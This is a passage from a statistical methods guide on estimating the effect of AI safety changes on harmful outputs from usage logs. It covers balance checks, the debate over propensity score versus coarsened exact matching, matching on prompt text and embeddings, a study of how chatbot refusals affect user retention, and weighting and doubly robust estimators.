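Here fₛ is the share of treated conversations in stratum s, and gₛ is the weighted share of controls. L1 is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the groups have no stratum in common. Wan leaves out the ½, which doubles the scale. In the constructed example, L1 falls from 0.6 to 0 after weighting.

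But L1 depends on the bins, and it is always zero after matching if the analyst calculates it with the bins used for CEM. In the earlier example, where the high-risk stratum turned out to contain very high-risk prompts, L1 on the finer bins was 0.4. The bins for the check should be finer than those for the matching. With many covariates, though, most strata contain only one or two conversations, and L1 is close to 1 even for two random samples from the same population.

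Mahalanobis distance is another way to combine the covariates. It adds up the differences after adjusting for each covariate's spread and for correlations between covariates. Researchers use it to measure balance in two ways. One is the distance between the groups' means:

D = √[(x̄₁ − x̄₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₀)]

where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are now lists of means and Σ is the covariance matrix. This misses everything that a comparison of means misses. The other is the average distance from each conversation to the nearest one in the opposite group, which shows whether conversations have close counterparts. King and Nielsen use this nearest-neighbor version. It falls when the analyst removes conversations that have no close counterpart, but it grows when the analyst deletes conversations at random, because the nearest remaining one is then usually further away. With three evenly distributed covariates that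 run from 0 to 1, the average distance is about 0.055 with 1,000 conversations in the opposite group and 0.111 with 125.

### Balance on predicted harm

All these measures can give a difference that barely biases the estimate as much weight as one that biases it badly. To give more weight to the differences that matter, the analyst can fit a model that predicts harm without the safety change, apply it to every conversation, and compare the two groups' average predictions. Statisticians call the prediction a prognostic score.

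In the constructed example, the model would predict harm in 1% of low-risk prompts and 8% of high-risk ones. The average predicted rate is 6.6% for the treated group and 2.4% for the controls, and the gap of 4.2 points equals the confounding in the raw comparison. In the example with suspended accounts, the SMD of 0.10 would correspond to a gap of 0.13 points, which is larger than the control group's harm rate. Comparing average predicted harm between the groups is probably the most useful single check for a safety study, because it has the same units as the final estimate.

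Checking balance with a model that predicts harmful outputs has two weaknesses. When harms are rare, there is little data for fitting the model, and a poor model can miss the covariate that matters. Fitting the model also requires outcomes, which the analyst should not see while choosing the matches. Using logs from before the release solves the second problem, and it may help with the first because those logs may contain more harmful outputs.

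No balance check can reveal confounders that the log doesn't record.

### Why significance tests are a poor check

Some studies test each covariate for a significant difference and take a large p-value as proof of balance. The result depends heavily on the sample size. For n treated conversations and n controls, the usual test statistic is

t ≈ SMD × √(n / 2)

With a million conversations in each group, an SMD of 0.005 gives t = 3.5, which is highly significant, but the imbalance is almost certainly harmless. With 50 in each group, an SMD of 0.3 gives t = 1.5, which isn't significant, although an imbalance that large could badly distort the estimate. In Austin's data before matching, sodium levels differed between the groups with p < 0.001, but the SMD was only 0.079.

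Matching discards data, so it can turn a significant difference into a non-significant one without improving balance. An SMD of 0.1 gives t = 7.1 with 10,000 pairs. If the analyst deleted 95% of the pairs at random and the SMD stayed the same, t would fall to 1.6 and the covariate would pass the test.

Austin's chance range for the SMD relies on the same arithmetic. It only helps the analyst judge whether an imbalance is larger than a correct score model would produce, and an imbalance within the range may still be too large to ignore.

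### What the matching discarded

Good balance between the matched groups gives no information about the conversations that matching left out. In the constructed example, one-to-one PSM without replacement produced 4,000 pairs that are perfectly balanced on risk, but only half of them are high-risk, compared with 80% of all treated prompts. The SMD between the matched treated conversations and all treated conversations is −0.66, a sign that the estimate no longer describes the whole treated group.

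Austin's heart attack study shows how easily readers can miss this. Matching kept 2,430 of the 3,049 patients with statin prescriptions, or 80%, and the balance was excellent. But the published counts show that it kept all 1,288 patients with prescriptions who did not have high blood lipids. All 619 dropped patients therefore had high blood lipids, the condition that statins treat.

The comparison of kept and dropped conversations recommended for CEM is therefore just as necessary after PSM, and it should include predicted harm.

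The number of controls can also be misleading when their weights differ. The effective sample size corrects for this, and in the constructed example it is about 3,100 for the 10,000 controls. Splitting off the very high-risk prompts reduces it further, to about 1,330, because 500 controls then have a weight of 12 each. The formula also applies to matching with replacement, where a control's weight is the number of times it serves as a match.

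The formula for effective sample size assumes that every outcome is equally variable. Outcomes vary more in high-risk conversations, which have the largest weights here. An effective size of 3,100 implies a standard error of 0.45 percentage points for the control rate, but the correct figure is 0.49. The formula also doesn't account for repeat users. The effective size is a good warning sign, but it can't replace a proper standard error.

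### The argument against propensity matching

King and Nielsen's criticism starts from two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomised experiment, a developer would toss a coin for each conversation to decide whether it gets the safety change. The groups would have similar covariates on average, but in any one experiment they would differ somewhat by chance. In a fully blocked experiment, the developer would pair conversations with identical covariates and then toss a coin within each pair. The groups would be identical on those covariates every time.

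PSM approximates the coin-toss experiment, because conversations with the same score had the same chance of treatment but may have little else in common. CEM and matching on Mahalanobis distance approximate the blocked experiment, which is more precise. King and Nielsen cite a study in which the standard errors of the two designs differed by up to a factor of six.

More seriously, they argue that PSM can make balance worse, which they call the PSM paradox. Once the matched conversations have nearly equal scores, the remaining differences in score contain almost no information about the covariates. Tightening the caliper further then deletes pairs more or less at random, which shrinks the sample and tends to make chance differences in the covariates larger.

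Ripollone gives an example with 12 people, four treated and eight untreated. Sex and race are perfectly balanced between the groups, so everyone has a propensity score of one third, and PSM picks four of the untreated people at random. Only 16 of the 70 possible choices keep the balance perfect, so matching makes balance worse 77% of the time.

According to King and Nielsen, greater imbalance also gives the analyst more freedom to choose the result. Two regression models that agree where there are plenty of data can disagree when they have to predict outcomes further away. King and Nielsen prove that

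difference between two models' estimates ≤ (K₁ + K₂) × average distance + h

The average distance is the nearest-neighbor measure described above. K₁ and K₂ limit how fast each model's predictions can change with the covariates, and h is how much the models disagree close to the data. Greater distances therefore allow the models to disagree more. An analyst who runs several models and reports the most appealing estimate will get a biased result, even if each model is unbiased on its own.

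King and Nielsen tested this on 100 simulated data sets, each with 100 treated units, 100 controls and two covariates. The true effect was 2. They tightened the matching in steps and estimated the effect at each step with 512 different regressions. At first the estimates moved closer together under both PSM and Mahalanobis matching. Then, under PSM, they spread apart again, and the largest of the 512 estimates moved further from the true effect. Under Mahalanobis matching, the spread kept shrinking and the largest estimate kept moving closer to the true effect.

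Another simulation combined data from a blocked experiment, a completely randomised experiment and 50 controls that resembled no treated unit. Mahalanobis matching and PSM both discarded the 50 controls first. Mahalanobis matching then discarded units from the completely randomised experiment before those from the blocked one, while PSM could not distinguish between the two.

King and Nielsen found the same pattern in data from two published studies. One used 3,141 survey responses to study a civic education program in Kenya, and the other used 2,627 country-years to study the effect of sudden cuts in foreign aid on armed conflict. In the Kenyan data, PSM made the imbalance worse than before any matching. In the aid data, it reduced the imbalance at first. In both, every further tightening of the PSM match increased the imbalance, while CEM and Mahalanobis matching reduced it. King and Nielsen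 report similar patterns in almost all of the more than 20 unpublished data sets they checked.

### The replies

King and Nielsen circulated a draft several years before publication, so some of the replies are older than the final paper. Ripollone tested their argument on the painkiller and pregnancy data from the insurance claims described earlier. After matching every treated person, Ripollone removed the worst-matched pair, measured the balance, and repeated this until one pair was left. Ripollone ran this test on 12 versions of the data, which had different numbers of covariates and shares of people treated.

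The paradox appeared in some versions, and it appeared sooner when the score included more covariates. But standard calipers, from 0.01 to 0.05 on the propensity score, always stopped the process near the point of lowest imbalance, so an analyst following normal practice would have avoided the paradox. Mahalanobis matching was not a safe alternative, because although it did better than PSM in the pregnancy data, it got worse in the painkiller data as covariates were added, and in one case it left the balance worse than before matching.

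Ripollone measured the distance between group means, while King and Nielsen measured the distance to the nearest neighbor, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Ripollone's groups were also farther apart before matching, and King and Nielsen agree that PSM helps most when groups start far apart.

Fukui (2023), in *Evaluating Different Covariate Balancing Methods*, found that the paradox is not specific to PSM. In simulated samples of 2,500, balance eventually worsened slightly under PSM, Mahalanobis matching and CEM as the matching became stricter. King and Nielsen had accepted that this can happen with any method, but they expected it to happen much later with methods other than PSM.

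Fukui's simulations also show that better balance does not always mean a better estimate. The table gives results for the setting with no unrecorded confounders, where the true effect was 0.5. Fukui followed each method with a regression on the covariates.

| Method | Units kept | Average SMD (absolute) | L1 | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without matching | 2,500 | 0.588 | not given | 0.056 |
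| PSM, three covariates in the score | 1,649 | 0.378 | 0.967 | 0.062 |
| PSM, four covariates in the score | 1,067 | 0.055 | 0.939 | 0.061 |
| Mahalanobis matching | 2,105 | 0.061 | 0.979 | 0.088 |
| CEM, automatic bins | 544 | 0.037 | 0.893 | 0.086 |
| CEM, 21 to 25 cut points | 108 | 0.025 | 0.511 | 0.203 |

The most finely binned CEM had the best balance but the largest error, because it kept only 108 units, while regression without matching had the worst balance and the smallest error. The comparison favors regression because the simulated outcome was a linear function of the covariates. The fourth covariate affected the treatment but not the outcome, so balancing it could not reduce confounding. The average SMD still gave it the same weight as the others, whereas a balance check on predicted outcomes would have given it none.

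Wan makes the most fundamental objection, that the imbalance PSM leaves is due to chance and so doesn't bias the estimate. King and Nielsen's imbalance measures are never negative, so they can't show that the differences cancel over many samples. If these measures rise as the sample shrinks, that shows larger chance differences, not confounding.

Wan also objects to the test with 512 regressions. In a small sample, estimates from different models spread out partly because each one is noisier. Picking the largest of 512 estimates would also give an extreme answer even in a randomised trial. Fukui adds that researchers rarely try so many models, so the average estimate would be more realistic than the largest.

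Jann (2017), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Be Used for Matching*, restates the mechanism in terms of variance. Deleting observations increases the variance, which makes large differences more likely. This suggests deleting fewer observations. Jann describes two methods that discard fewer controls than one-to-one matching. Radius matching uses every control within the caliper, and kernel matching also gives closer controls more weight. King and Nielsen say their results don't necessarily apply to weighting or stratification by the propensity score.

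### Why studies disagree about which method balances better

Several studies find that CEM gives better balance than PSM, while Wan finds the reverse. They are measuring different things.

| Work | Measure of imbalance | Better balance |
|---|---|---|
| King and Nielsen | Distance to the nearest unit in the other group | CEM |
| Ripollone | Distance between group means | CEM |
| Fukui | L1 distance | CEM |
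| Wan | SMDs averaged over many simulated samples, keeping their signs | PSM |

Suppose PSM gives an SMD of +0.05 in one sample and −0.05 in the next, while CEM gives +0.02 in both. CEM has better balance in each sample, but averaged over the two, PSM's SMD is zero and CEM's is still +0.02. CEM's imbalance keeps the same sign because it comes from systematic differences within the bins. In Wan's simulations, this imbalance did not approach zero as the sample grew from 2,500 to 12,500.

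Wan's measure is therefore good for comparing methods in simulations, but a developer can't calculate it from one log. The developer has to work with the imbalance in that log, whatever its cause. Errors from chance imbalance would average out over many logs, but they still affect the estimate from one. For example, if the treated group happens to contain more dangerous prompts, the safety change will look less effective than it was.

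An ordinary confidence interval allows for chance imbalance, as it does in a randomised trial, but not for systematic imbalance. In a large log, a CEM imbalance of 0.02 on a strong confounder can therefore matter more than its size suggests, because the interval may be narrow and centred on the wrong value. Adjusting for the original covariates by regression can reduce the error from both kinds of imbalance. King and Nielsen's concern about choosing among regressions is reasonable, but the developer can address it by writing down the regression before looking at the outcomes.

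### How much of the paradox remains in a usage log

For rare harms, chance imbalance is usually a small part of the total uncertainty, for the same reason that PSM loses little precision. In the earlier example, a tenth of conversations have a 1% risk of harm and the rest have none. If the safety change halves harm, then with 5,000 pairs chance imbalance would typically move the estimated effect by 0.006 percentage points. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.055 points, nine times as large.

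Losing pairs is therefore a bigger danger than the paradox. If an unnecessarily strict caliper cut 20,000 pairs to those 5,000, the standard error would double. King and Nielsen's advice not to tighten the match without checking what it achieves is sound, though the main reason to follow it in a usage log differs from theirs. They also concede that PSM is easier to justify when a very large sample remains after matching, as it often will with usage logs.

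The warning applies most directly when the groups are already similar before matching. A router that picks out dangerous prompts creates large differences between the groups, so PSM has plenty of imbalance to remove. A staged rollout to similar regions may create almost no differences, and a randomised holdout creates only chance ones. Discarding pairs by propensity score in a holdout would throw away data for no gain, so the developer should keep every conversation and use regression to adjust for any covariates that differ by chance.

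King and Nielsen recommend that analysts routinely plot imbalance against the number of observations removed. For a safety study, the plot should show the SMDs, the gap in predicted harm, and, as a separate line, the share of treated conversations kept. A sensible caliper is the widest one at which the gap in predicted harm is small compared with the effect the developer hopes to detect. If no caliper makes the gap that small, the score model probably needs revising.

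## Matching on conversation text and combining the methods

In most usage logs, the prompt is the main confounder. A router or filter uses the prompt to decide whether the safety change applies, and the user's request largely determines whether a reply can do harm. Even in the constructed example, where prompts differed only in risk, one overly broad label hid half the effect.

Raw text has far too many dimensions to bin directly. *Matching with Text Data* (Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues, 2018) uses nurses' notes on 2,401 hospital patients, which contain 14,266 different terms. Recording only whether each term appears would create 2^14,266 strata. Matching on how often each word appears is stricter still, because only texts with identical word frequencies would match (Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, 2020, *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*). The analyst needs a much shorter summary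 of the prompt that keeps whatever influenced both the safety change and the risk of harm.

The summary should cover only text from before the safety change could affect the conversation. If the change is a new system prompt and the analyst summarises the whole logged context, including the system prompt, the summary reveals which version served the conversation. Overlap then disappears, even though each user could have had either version. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) studies a related problem, in which certain words in a document define the treatment. In its simulations, removing those words before summarising the text improved overlap and reduced bias. In a usage log, the analyst can leave out system prompts, safety notices and anything the new version wrote.

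### Labels, scores and embeddings

The simplest summary is a topic or risk label that a classifier assigns from the prompt. Labels are easy to explain and to match on exactly. They work best when the analyst knows which part of the text mattered. Mozer and colleagues note that if the confounder is a known word or phrase, the analyst can measure it directly and needs no general text method. For example, if a filter searches prompts for 40 terms, the log should record whether it found any. A broad label such as "cybersecurity" is riskier because it may cover both homework and a planned attack.

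A moderation score is a classifier's single-number estimate of how harmful a text is. It is finer than a label, but prompts with the same score may have nothing else in common. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals, gives an example from public chat logs in which a request to "Write a python code to destroy world" and an exam question about the facial nerve both scored about 0.012. Two prompts with equal propensity scores can be just as different, but those differences average out over many pairs. With moderation scores, this happens only if the score captures everything in the prompt that influenced treatment assignment.

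An embedding is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that a neural network produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The analyst can use embeddings to find near-duplicate prompts or include them in a propensity model. Coarsened exact matching on embeddings is unworkable, since with 1,024 numbers per embedding, even two bins for each number would make about 10^308 strata.

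An embedding can also leave out the confounder. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space* (2026) points out that researchers who control for an embedding assume, usually without saying so, that it contains everything in the text they need to adjust for. This assumption is unproven for the standard pretrained embeddings. A low-dimensional embedding isn't enough by itself, because it may capture the wrong features of the text. For example, an embedding that mostly captures topic might hardly distinguish a worried parent's question about a drug from one asked by someone planning an overdose.

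A language model can supply a more targeted summary. *Using LLMs to Directly Guess Conditional Expectations Can Improve Efficiency* (2025) proposes asking one to guess the treatment and the outcome for each case and adding the guesses to the embedding as extra predictors. This made estimates more precise in data from online jewelry auctions. For a safety study, the language model would read only the prompt and guess how likely the old version was to give a harmful reply. That guess is a rough version of the predicted harm the analyst should already be using to check balance, and getting it doesn't require fitting a model to hundreds of logged harmful outputs.

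### What studies of document matching found

Roberts and colleagues developed topical inverse regression matching, which matches documents on both their content and how likely they were to be treated. The method first fits a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together. It then calculates a score for each document from the words that predict treatment beyond what the topics explain. Finally, it applies coarsened exact matching to the topic shares and the score. By default, each topic has only two bins, split at a share of 0.1, which roughly separates documents that discuss the topic from those that don't.

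They don't use the propensity score alone because it might pair a post about a protest with a post about pornography if censors were equally likely to delete either. The pairing may be statistically sound, but someone reading the two posts can't tell whether the method worked.

They tested the method on 3,201 articles about international relations, with a simulated treatment and outcome. The true effect was −0.2, and the only confounder was whether the article used quantitative methods, which they left out of the matching variables. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulations.

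| Matching on | Average error | Intervals containing the true effect | Treated articles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.113 | 0% | 620 |
| Topics only | −0.034 | 55% | 549 |
| Treatment-related words only | −0.032 | 46% | 496 |
| Both | −0.022 | 83% | 393 |

Matching on both removed four fifths of the bias, which is a good result given that the method was not given the confounder. But it also discarded more than a third of the treated articles, and the intervals still excluded the true effect more often than they should.

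Roberts and colleagues also applied the method to Weibo, a Chinese social network, comparing posts that censors had removed with nearly identical posts they had missed. Users who lost a post were more likely to be censored again over the following weeks but did not post less. Few posts had a close match, so these results come from a matched sample of 879.

In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Imai and Nakamura (2025) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They had an open language model reproduce each post and used the model's internal representation to summarise the text. A neural network then reduced this representation to the part that helps predict the outcome. With all 75,324 posts available, they found that censorship did reduce later posting, and that it raised the risk of further censorship by much more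 than the original study estimated.

They then added a measure of censorship-related keywords to see how much each estimate would change. For the rate of later censorship, the original method's estimate changed by 20% and theirs by 0.7%. But when they restricted their method to the 879 matched posts, its estimate also changed by 20%, so for this outcome the advantage seems to come from keeping the whole sample rather than from capturing the text better.

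The results also depended on the choice of embedding. One recent embedding model gave results similar to Imai and Nakamura's, but with an older one, Sentence-BERT, censorship appeared to make later censorship less likely. A developer should therefore repeat the analysis with at least two embedding models. Imai and Nakamura's approach would be difficult to apply to rare harms, because the network needs many outcomes to learn which parts of the text matter.

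Mozer and colleagues compared 130 ways of matching articles from Fox News with articles from CNN, each combining one of 26 text summaries with one of five measures of distance. They asked people to rate how similar the matched articles were, from 0 to 10. Coarsened exact matching did poorly. With ten topics and two bins, it produced 1,605 pairs with an average rating of 1.41. With 30 topics and three bins, the average rating rose to 5.69, but only 50 pairs were left. Because the number of topics and the number of bins changed together, either could explain the difference. Matching on the cosine between weighted word counts produced 582 pairs with an average rating of 7.06.

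Matching texts that seem similar to a reader does not necessarily remove confounding, as their medical example shows. They estimated how an ultrasound scan of the heart affected the survival of patients with sepsis. Before matching, the nurses' notes mentioned a heart-failure drug for 10% of the treated patients and 28% of the others. Propensity matching on the numerical records barely reduced this gap. Matching each treated patient to the one with the most similar notes, among those with nearly equal propensity scores, reduced it considerably. Yet the estimated gain in survival only changed from 4.8 to 5.0 percentage points, each with a standard error of about 2 points. Either the notes contained little information about confounders beyond what was in the numerical records, or the text matching didn't capture it.

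**More text can make the estimate worse.** *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) compared matching with double machine learning. As Frauen and colleagues describe it, double machine learning predicts the treatment and the outcome with flexible models, then estimates the effect from what the predictions leave unexplained. The study used real newsgroup posts with a simulated treatment and outcome. The hidden confounder was whether a post was about computers, and the true effect was 2. One of the text summaries came from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an embedding as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text.

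| Text summary | Method | Bias | Treated posts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Raw difference | 0.153 | all |
| Topics and treatment-related words | CEM | 0.115 | 2.2% |
| Topics and treatment-related words | Double machine learning | 0.066 | not given |
| Embedding | Double machine learning | 0.187 | not given |
| All sparse features | CEM | 0.036 | 0.3% |
| Selected sparse features | CEM | 0.031 | 15.3% |
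| Selected sparse features | Double machine learning | 0.060 | not given |

Adjusting for the full embedding was worse than not adjusting, and none of the intervals from double machine learning contained the true effect. Coarsened exact matching on a few selected features had the smallest bias, but it dropped 85% of the treated posts. Dropping them was harmless here because the simulated effect was the same for every post. In a usage log, the dropped conversations might be the ones where the safety change mattered most. The results were mixed when several labels confounded the comparison at once, which is closer to real prompts.

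### Refusals in public chat logs

Kireyev's study estimates how a refusal in the model's first reply affects whether the user sends another message. This is much closer to the developer's problem than newspaper articles are, although the study does not measure how a safety change affects harm. Its 1,025 covariates are the 1,024 numbers in the embedding of the first prompt and that prompt's moderation score.

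The design relies on the randomness in how chatbots generate text, which means a model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. In Kireyev's worked example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo opened with exactly the same request for a cartoon plot, and the model refused nine times and complied once. If chance alone decided which of the ten got an answer, comparing what the users did next resembles a small randomised experiment.

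The data come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a public demonstration site, and from WildChat. They cover 15 models, four of which appear in two separate samples of conversations, so there are 19 cases. Kireyev kept only prompts with a moderation score above 0.01, since the models refused little else, and used four estimators:

- matching on the moderation score alone, within 0.1
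- matching on the score and the embedding together, which pairs near-duplicate prompts
- a doubly robust estimate from all the conversations, which combines a model of refusals with a model of users' behavior
- the same estimate restricted to conversations whose predicted chance of refusal was between 0.1 and 0.9

Thirteen of the 19 cases had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points according to the doubly robust estimate. The other six showed no distinguishable effect.

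Adjustment made a large difference in some cases. Users of Koala-13b, an open chatbot, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the doubly robust estimate was a drop of only 3.1 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point drop to a 0.2-point gain. Kireyev's explanation is that models refuse risky prompts more often, and the people who send them tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. Matching on the moderation score gives a drop of 16.0 points, and adding the embedding gives 10.6, so the adjustment removed between about a quarter and 85% of the raw gap, depending on the estimator.

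The doubly robust and near-duplicate estimates differed by a median of only 1.2 points, which is reassuring about most of the other cases. The largest difference, 13.2 points, was for an early version of GPT-4 with only 330 matched pairs. The two estimators also rest on different evidence. The argument from random sampling is strong for identical prompts, weaker for similar ones, and weakest for the many prompts with no near-duplicate. For Vicuna-13b, another open chatbot, near-duplicate matching found 61 pairs for 537 refusals. The doubly robust estimate covers the rest under the assumption that the embedding and the moderation score contain every confounder.

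Kireyev's estimates also rely on boosted trees to model the embedding. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) found that, in a simulated labor market, decision trees performed poorly on embeddings because they split on one number at a time, while meaning varies smoothly across many. Moderately sized neural networks did better in that simulation. Kireyev's estimates might therefore still contain some confounding from the text, and repeating them with a small neural network would be a useful check.

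In one case, accounting for repeat users mattered even more than the choice of estimator. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a refusal appeared to raise the share of users who continued by 8.2 percentage points. Treating the 29,936 conversations as independent gives an interval from 6.0 to 10.3. Clustering by user makes the standard error 6.55 times as large, and the interval then runs from −5.9 to 22.2, which includes zero. The log provides about as much information on this question as 700 independent conversations. Much of the apparent increase came from users trying again after a refusal, and 41% of their next messages were empty, which prompted the model for another reply.

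Repeat users also complicate the matching. In the three largest WildChat samples, between 77% and 84% of the near-duplicate pairs came from the same IP address. After a refusal, a user may paste the same prompt into a new conversation. In that case the two conversations in the pair aren't independent, and the study would count the first as abandoned although the user never left. When Kireyev allowed only pairs from different addresses, the estimated loss for one version of GPT-4 Turbo grew from 11.9 to 27.6 points, though the conversations in these pairs were also less similar to each other.

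Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the predicted chance of refusal was above 0.9. That left few comparable answers and an interval 23 points wide, so Kireyev excluded the model from the main results. The models with the strictest refusals may be the hardest to study with this design.

### What carries over to harmful outputs

A developer can reuse much of this procedure when the outcome is harm, including embedding the first prompt, restricting the study to prompts with some risk, pairing near-duplicates, clustering by user and setting minimum standards for precision. Labeling is also cheap. Kireyev's refusal labels cost about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. The restriction to risky prompts needs adjusting, because harm can also begin with an innocent-looking prompt, and a cutoff on the moderation score would exclude those conversations.

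Random sampling determines whether a given model refuses, but not which conversations get a new filter or a safer model. If two people send the same question about a toxic chemical and only one reaches the safer model, something other than the text made the difference. It may be the date, the region or a history of flags on the account, and a history of flags probably predicts harm. Matching on text therefore can't replace matching on those covariates. It would be enough only if the developer had added randomness to the assignment.

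The developer also cannot treat refusal as a proxy for the safety change and compare refused prompts with answered ones. That comparison would show that refusals are less harmful than answers, which is true almost by definition. Refusal is also a poor proxy because a safety change may make answers more careful, or may add refusals mostly to harmless requests.

Rare outcomes are the other obstacle. In the GPT-4 Turbo sample, more than a third of users continued after an answer, so a few hundred pairs were informative. The GPT-3.5 Turbo sample had 739 near-duplicate pairs. If a safety change cut the rate of harmful outputs from 0.10% to 0.05%, that many pairs would contain about one harmful output in total. Near-duplicates are useful for checking whether a larger analysis is comparing similar prompts, but there will rarely be enough of them to provide the main estimate.

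Finally, calendar time is likely to matter more when the outcome is harm than when it is whether users continue after an answer. GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate rose from 8.4% to 25.4% within five months, yet adding the date to the covariates changed Kireyev's estimates by at most 0.13 points. Users' tendency to continue had stayed fairly constant over that period. Harm rates can drift a lot within the life of one model, as OpenAI's production data showed, so a safety study should include the date as a covariate.

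### Exact matching first, then the propensity score

The two matching methods fail in different ways, so they are useful together. The analyst can match exactly on the few covariates that matter most and use the propensity score for the rest.

Week, language, product and risk band are sensible choices for the exact step. Four weeks, ten languages, three products and five risk bands make 600 cells, so 300,000 treated conversations would average 500 per cell, although the rarest languages will need merging. Week should be included only if treated and control conversations exist in the same week, as they do with a router or a staged rollout.

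Within each cell, the analyst matches or weights by a propensity score that includes the remaining covariates, such as the exact moderation score and a summary of the text. In the constructed example, a propensity score that uses the finer risk measure would separate the very high-risk prompts from the others labeled high-risk, raising the estimated fall from 3.3 points to the correct 6.5.

The analyst should fit the score separately for each important group, or include interactions with the group. In the earlier example, a single regression with one term for topic and one for length gave every conversation a score of 0.5. Matching exactly on topic would not fix this, because long and short prompts within a topic would still have the same score. A separate regression for each topic would give long cybersecurity prompts a score of 0.8 and short ones 0.2, and the estimate would be right. Six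 hundred regressions would be too many, so a reasonable compromise is to fit one for each risk band, with week, language and product as terms.

If several controls fall within the caliper, the analyst can choose the one whose prompt is most similar to the treated prompt, as Mozer and colleagues did with nurses' notes. This adds little precision when harm is rare, but it produces pairs that a person can read. Roberts and colleagues consider this a crucial advantage of matching on text, because a reader may notice a distinction missing from the summary, such as whether an event was a protest or a parade. With usage logs, privacy rules may limit who can read the pairs. Reading a few hundred pairs from consenting users, or having a language model compare the rest, would still catch serious failures.

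The last step is a regression on the matched data, in which the most useful term is probably each conversation's predicted harm. The overall effect is then

effect on the treated = Σ_c (n₁c / N₁) × effect_c

where n₁c is the number of treated conversations in cell c before matching and N₁ is their total. If harm affects 0.05% of the 300,000 treated conversations, there are only 150 harmful outputs among 600 cells. The analyst should therefore estimate effects for a few large groups, such as risk bands, and not for single cells.

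### Weighting and doubly robust alternatives

Pairing discards controls, which wastes data when the control group is large or harm is rare. Four other methods use the same covariates differently, and any of them can replace pairing in the second step.

**Fine stratification**, which reweights the controls within narrow bands of the propensity score, kept every complication in the painkiller data. It is a good default when the safety change reached a small share of traffic and the score balances the covariates well. Standard errors are also simpler to estimate than for matching with replacement, because the analyst can resample whole users and repeat every step, from fitting the score to calculating the effect.

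**Entropy balancing** weights the controls without using a propensity score. It looks for the most even weights that make the controls' average on each chosen covariate exactly equal to the treated average. If the risk of harm without the change is a weighted sum of those covariates, equal averages remove all the confounding they cause. The method suits a log with a few dozen well-chosen covariates and plenty of controls, especially when repeated attempts to improve the propensity score have left some covariates unbalanced. It may have no solution when overlap is poor. For example, if 60% of the treated prompts were very high-risk and no control prompt was, no weights could reproduce that share.

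**Cardinality matching** finds the largest matched sample that meets preset limits on imbalance, such as an SMD below 0.05 on every covariate. *Applied comparison of large‐scale propensity score matching and cardinality matching* (Fortin, Johnston and Schuemie, 2021) compared it with propensity score matching on insurance records of 172,117 people starting one of two types of blood pressure drug. Cardinality matching did best in small samples. In samples of 860 people, propensity matching with a caliper of 0.1 left about a third of the matching covariates with an SMD above 0.1, while cardinality matching left none and kept more people.

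Better balance did not clearly mean less bias. Fortin and colleagues measured bias with 105 outcomes that neither drug should affect. In the samples of 860, the expected error on the log scale fell from 0.28 before matching to 0.13 with propensity matching and 0.08 with cardinality matching, but the uncertainty ranges for the two methods overlapped almost completely. Cardinality matching also needs a lot of memory. On a machine with 64 gigabytes, it failed on the full data with 1,237 covariates (about 220 million values) but worked with 717. A million conversations with Kireyev's 1,025 covariates would have more than a billion values. Cardinality matching is therefore the better choice when treated conversations are scarce, perhaps a few thousand, and losing any of them would weaken the estimate.

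**Doubly robust estimation** combines a propensity score e(X) with a model m(X) that predicts harm without the safety change. For the effect on the treated, one common version is

effect = (1/n₁) × [Σ_treated (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) − Σ_control wᵢ × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))]

where n₁ is the number of treated conversations and wᵢ = e(Xᵢ) / (1 − e(Xᵢ)). (Kireyev's main text prints the version for the average effect over everyone, while the worked example uses the one for the treated.) The first sum compares the treated conversations with their predicted harm. The second uses the controls to correct the prediction.

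The constructed example shows why one correct model is enough. Suppose the harm model is wrong and predicts 2.4% for every prompt. The treated rate is 3.3%, which is 0.9 points above the prediction. With the correct weights of 0.25 and 4, the control rate is 6.6%, which is 4.2 points above the prediction. The estimate is 0.9 − 4.2 = −3.3 points, which is correct. Now suppose the propensity score is wrong and is always 0.5, but the harm model correctly predicts 1% and 8%. The treated rate is 3.3 points below its average prediction of 6.6%, and the controls match their predictions exactly, so the estimate is again −3.3 points.

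Doubly robust estimation is the strongest option when there are many covariates, including text, and enough harmful outputs to fit a model. The analyst should fit the propensity score model and the harm model on one part of the log and apply them to another. With only a few dozen harmful outputs, the harm model will be poor and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the propensity score. Poor overlap is also easier to miss than in matching, as it is with ordinary regression. Zhong and colleagues raise the same concern about double machine learning, and their results for full embeddings show how large the error can be.

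None of the four methods corrects for an interaction the analyst leaves out. If the analyst enters topic and length separately in the earlier example, each is already balanced, so entropy balancing leaves every weight at 1, cardinality matching keeps the whole sample, and fine stratification puts every conversation in one stratum. A doubly robust estimate also fails if both of its models omit the interaction. All four then give an estimated increase in harm of 0.9 points, when the safety change actually cut harm by 3.3 points. Adding the product of topic and length corrects all four estimates, so checking the balance of such products matters more here than the choice of method.

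## Testing the estimate for unmeasured confounding

Propensity score matching, coarsened exact matching, and the weighting and doubly robust methods adjust only for what the log records. If treated and control conversations differ in some unrecorded way that affects harm, the estimate will be biased, and a larger log will narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

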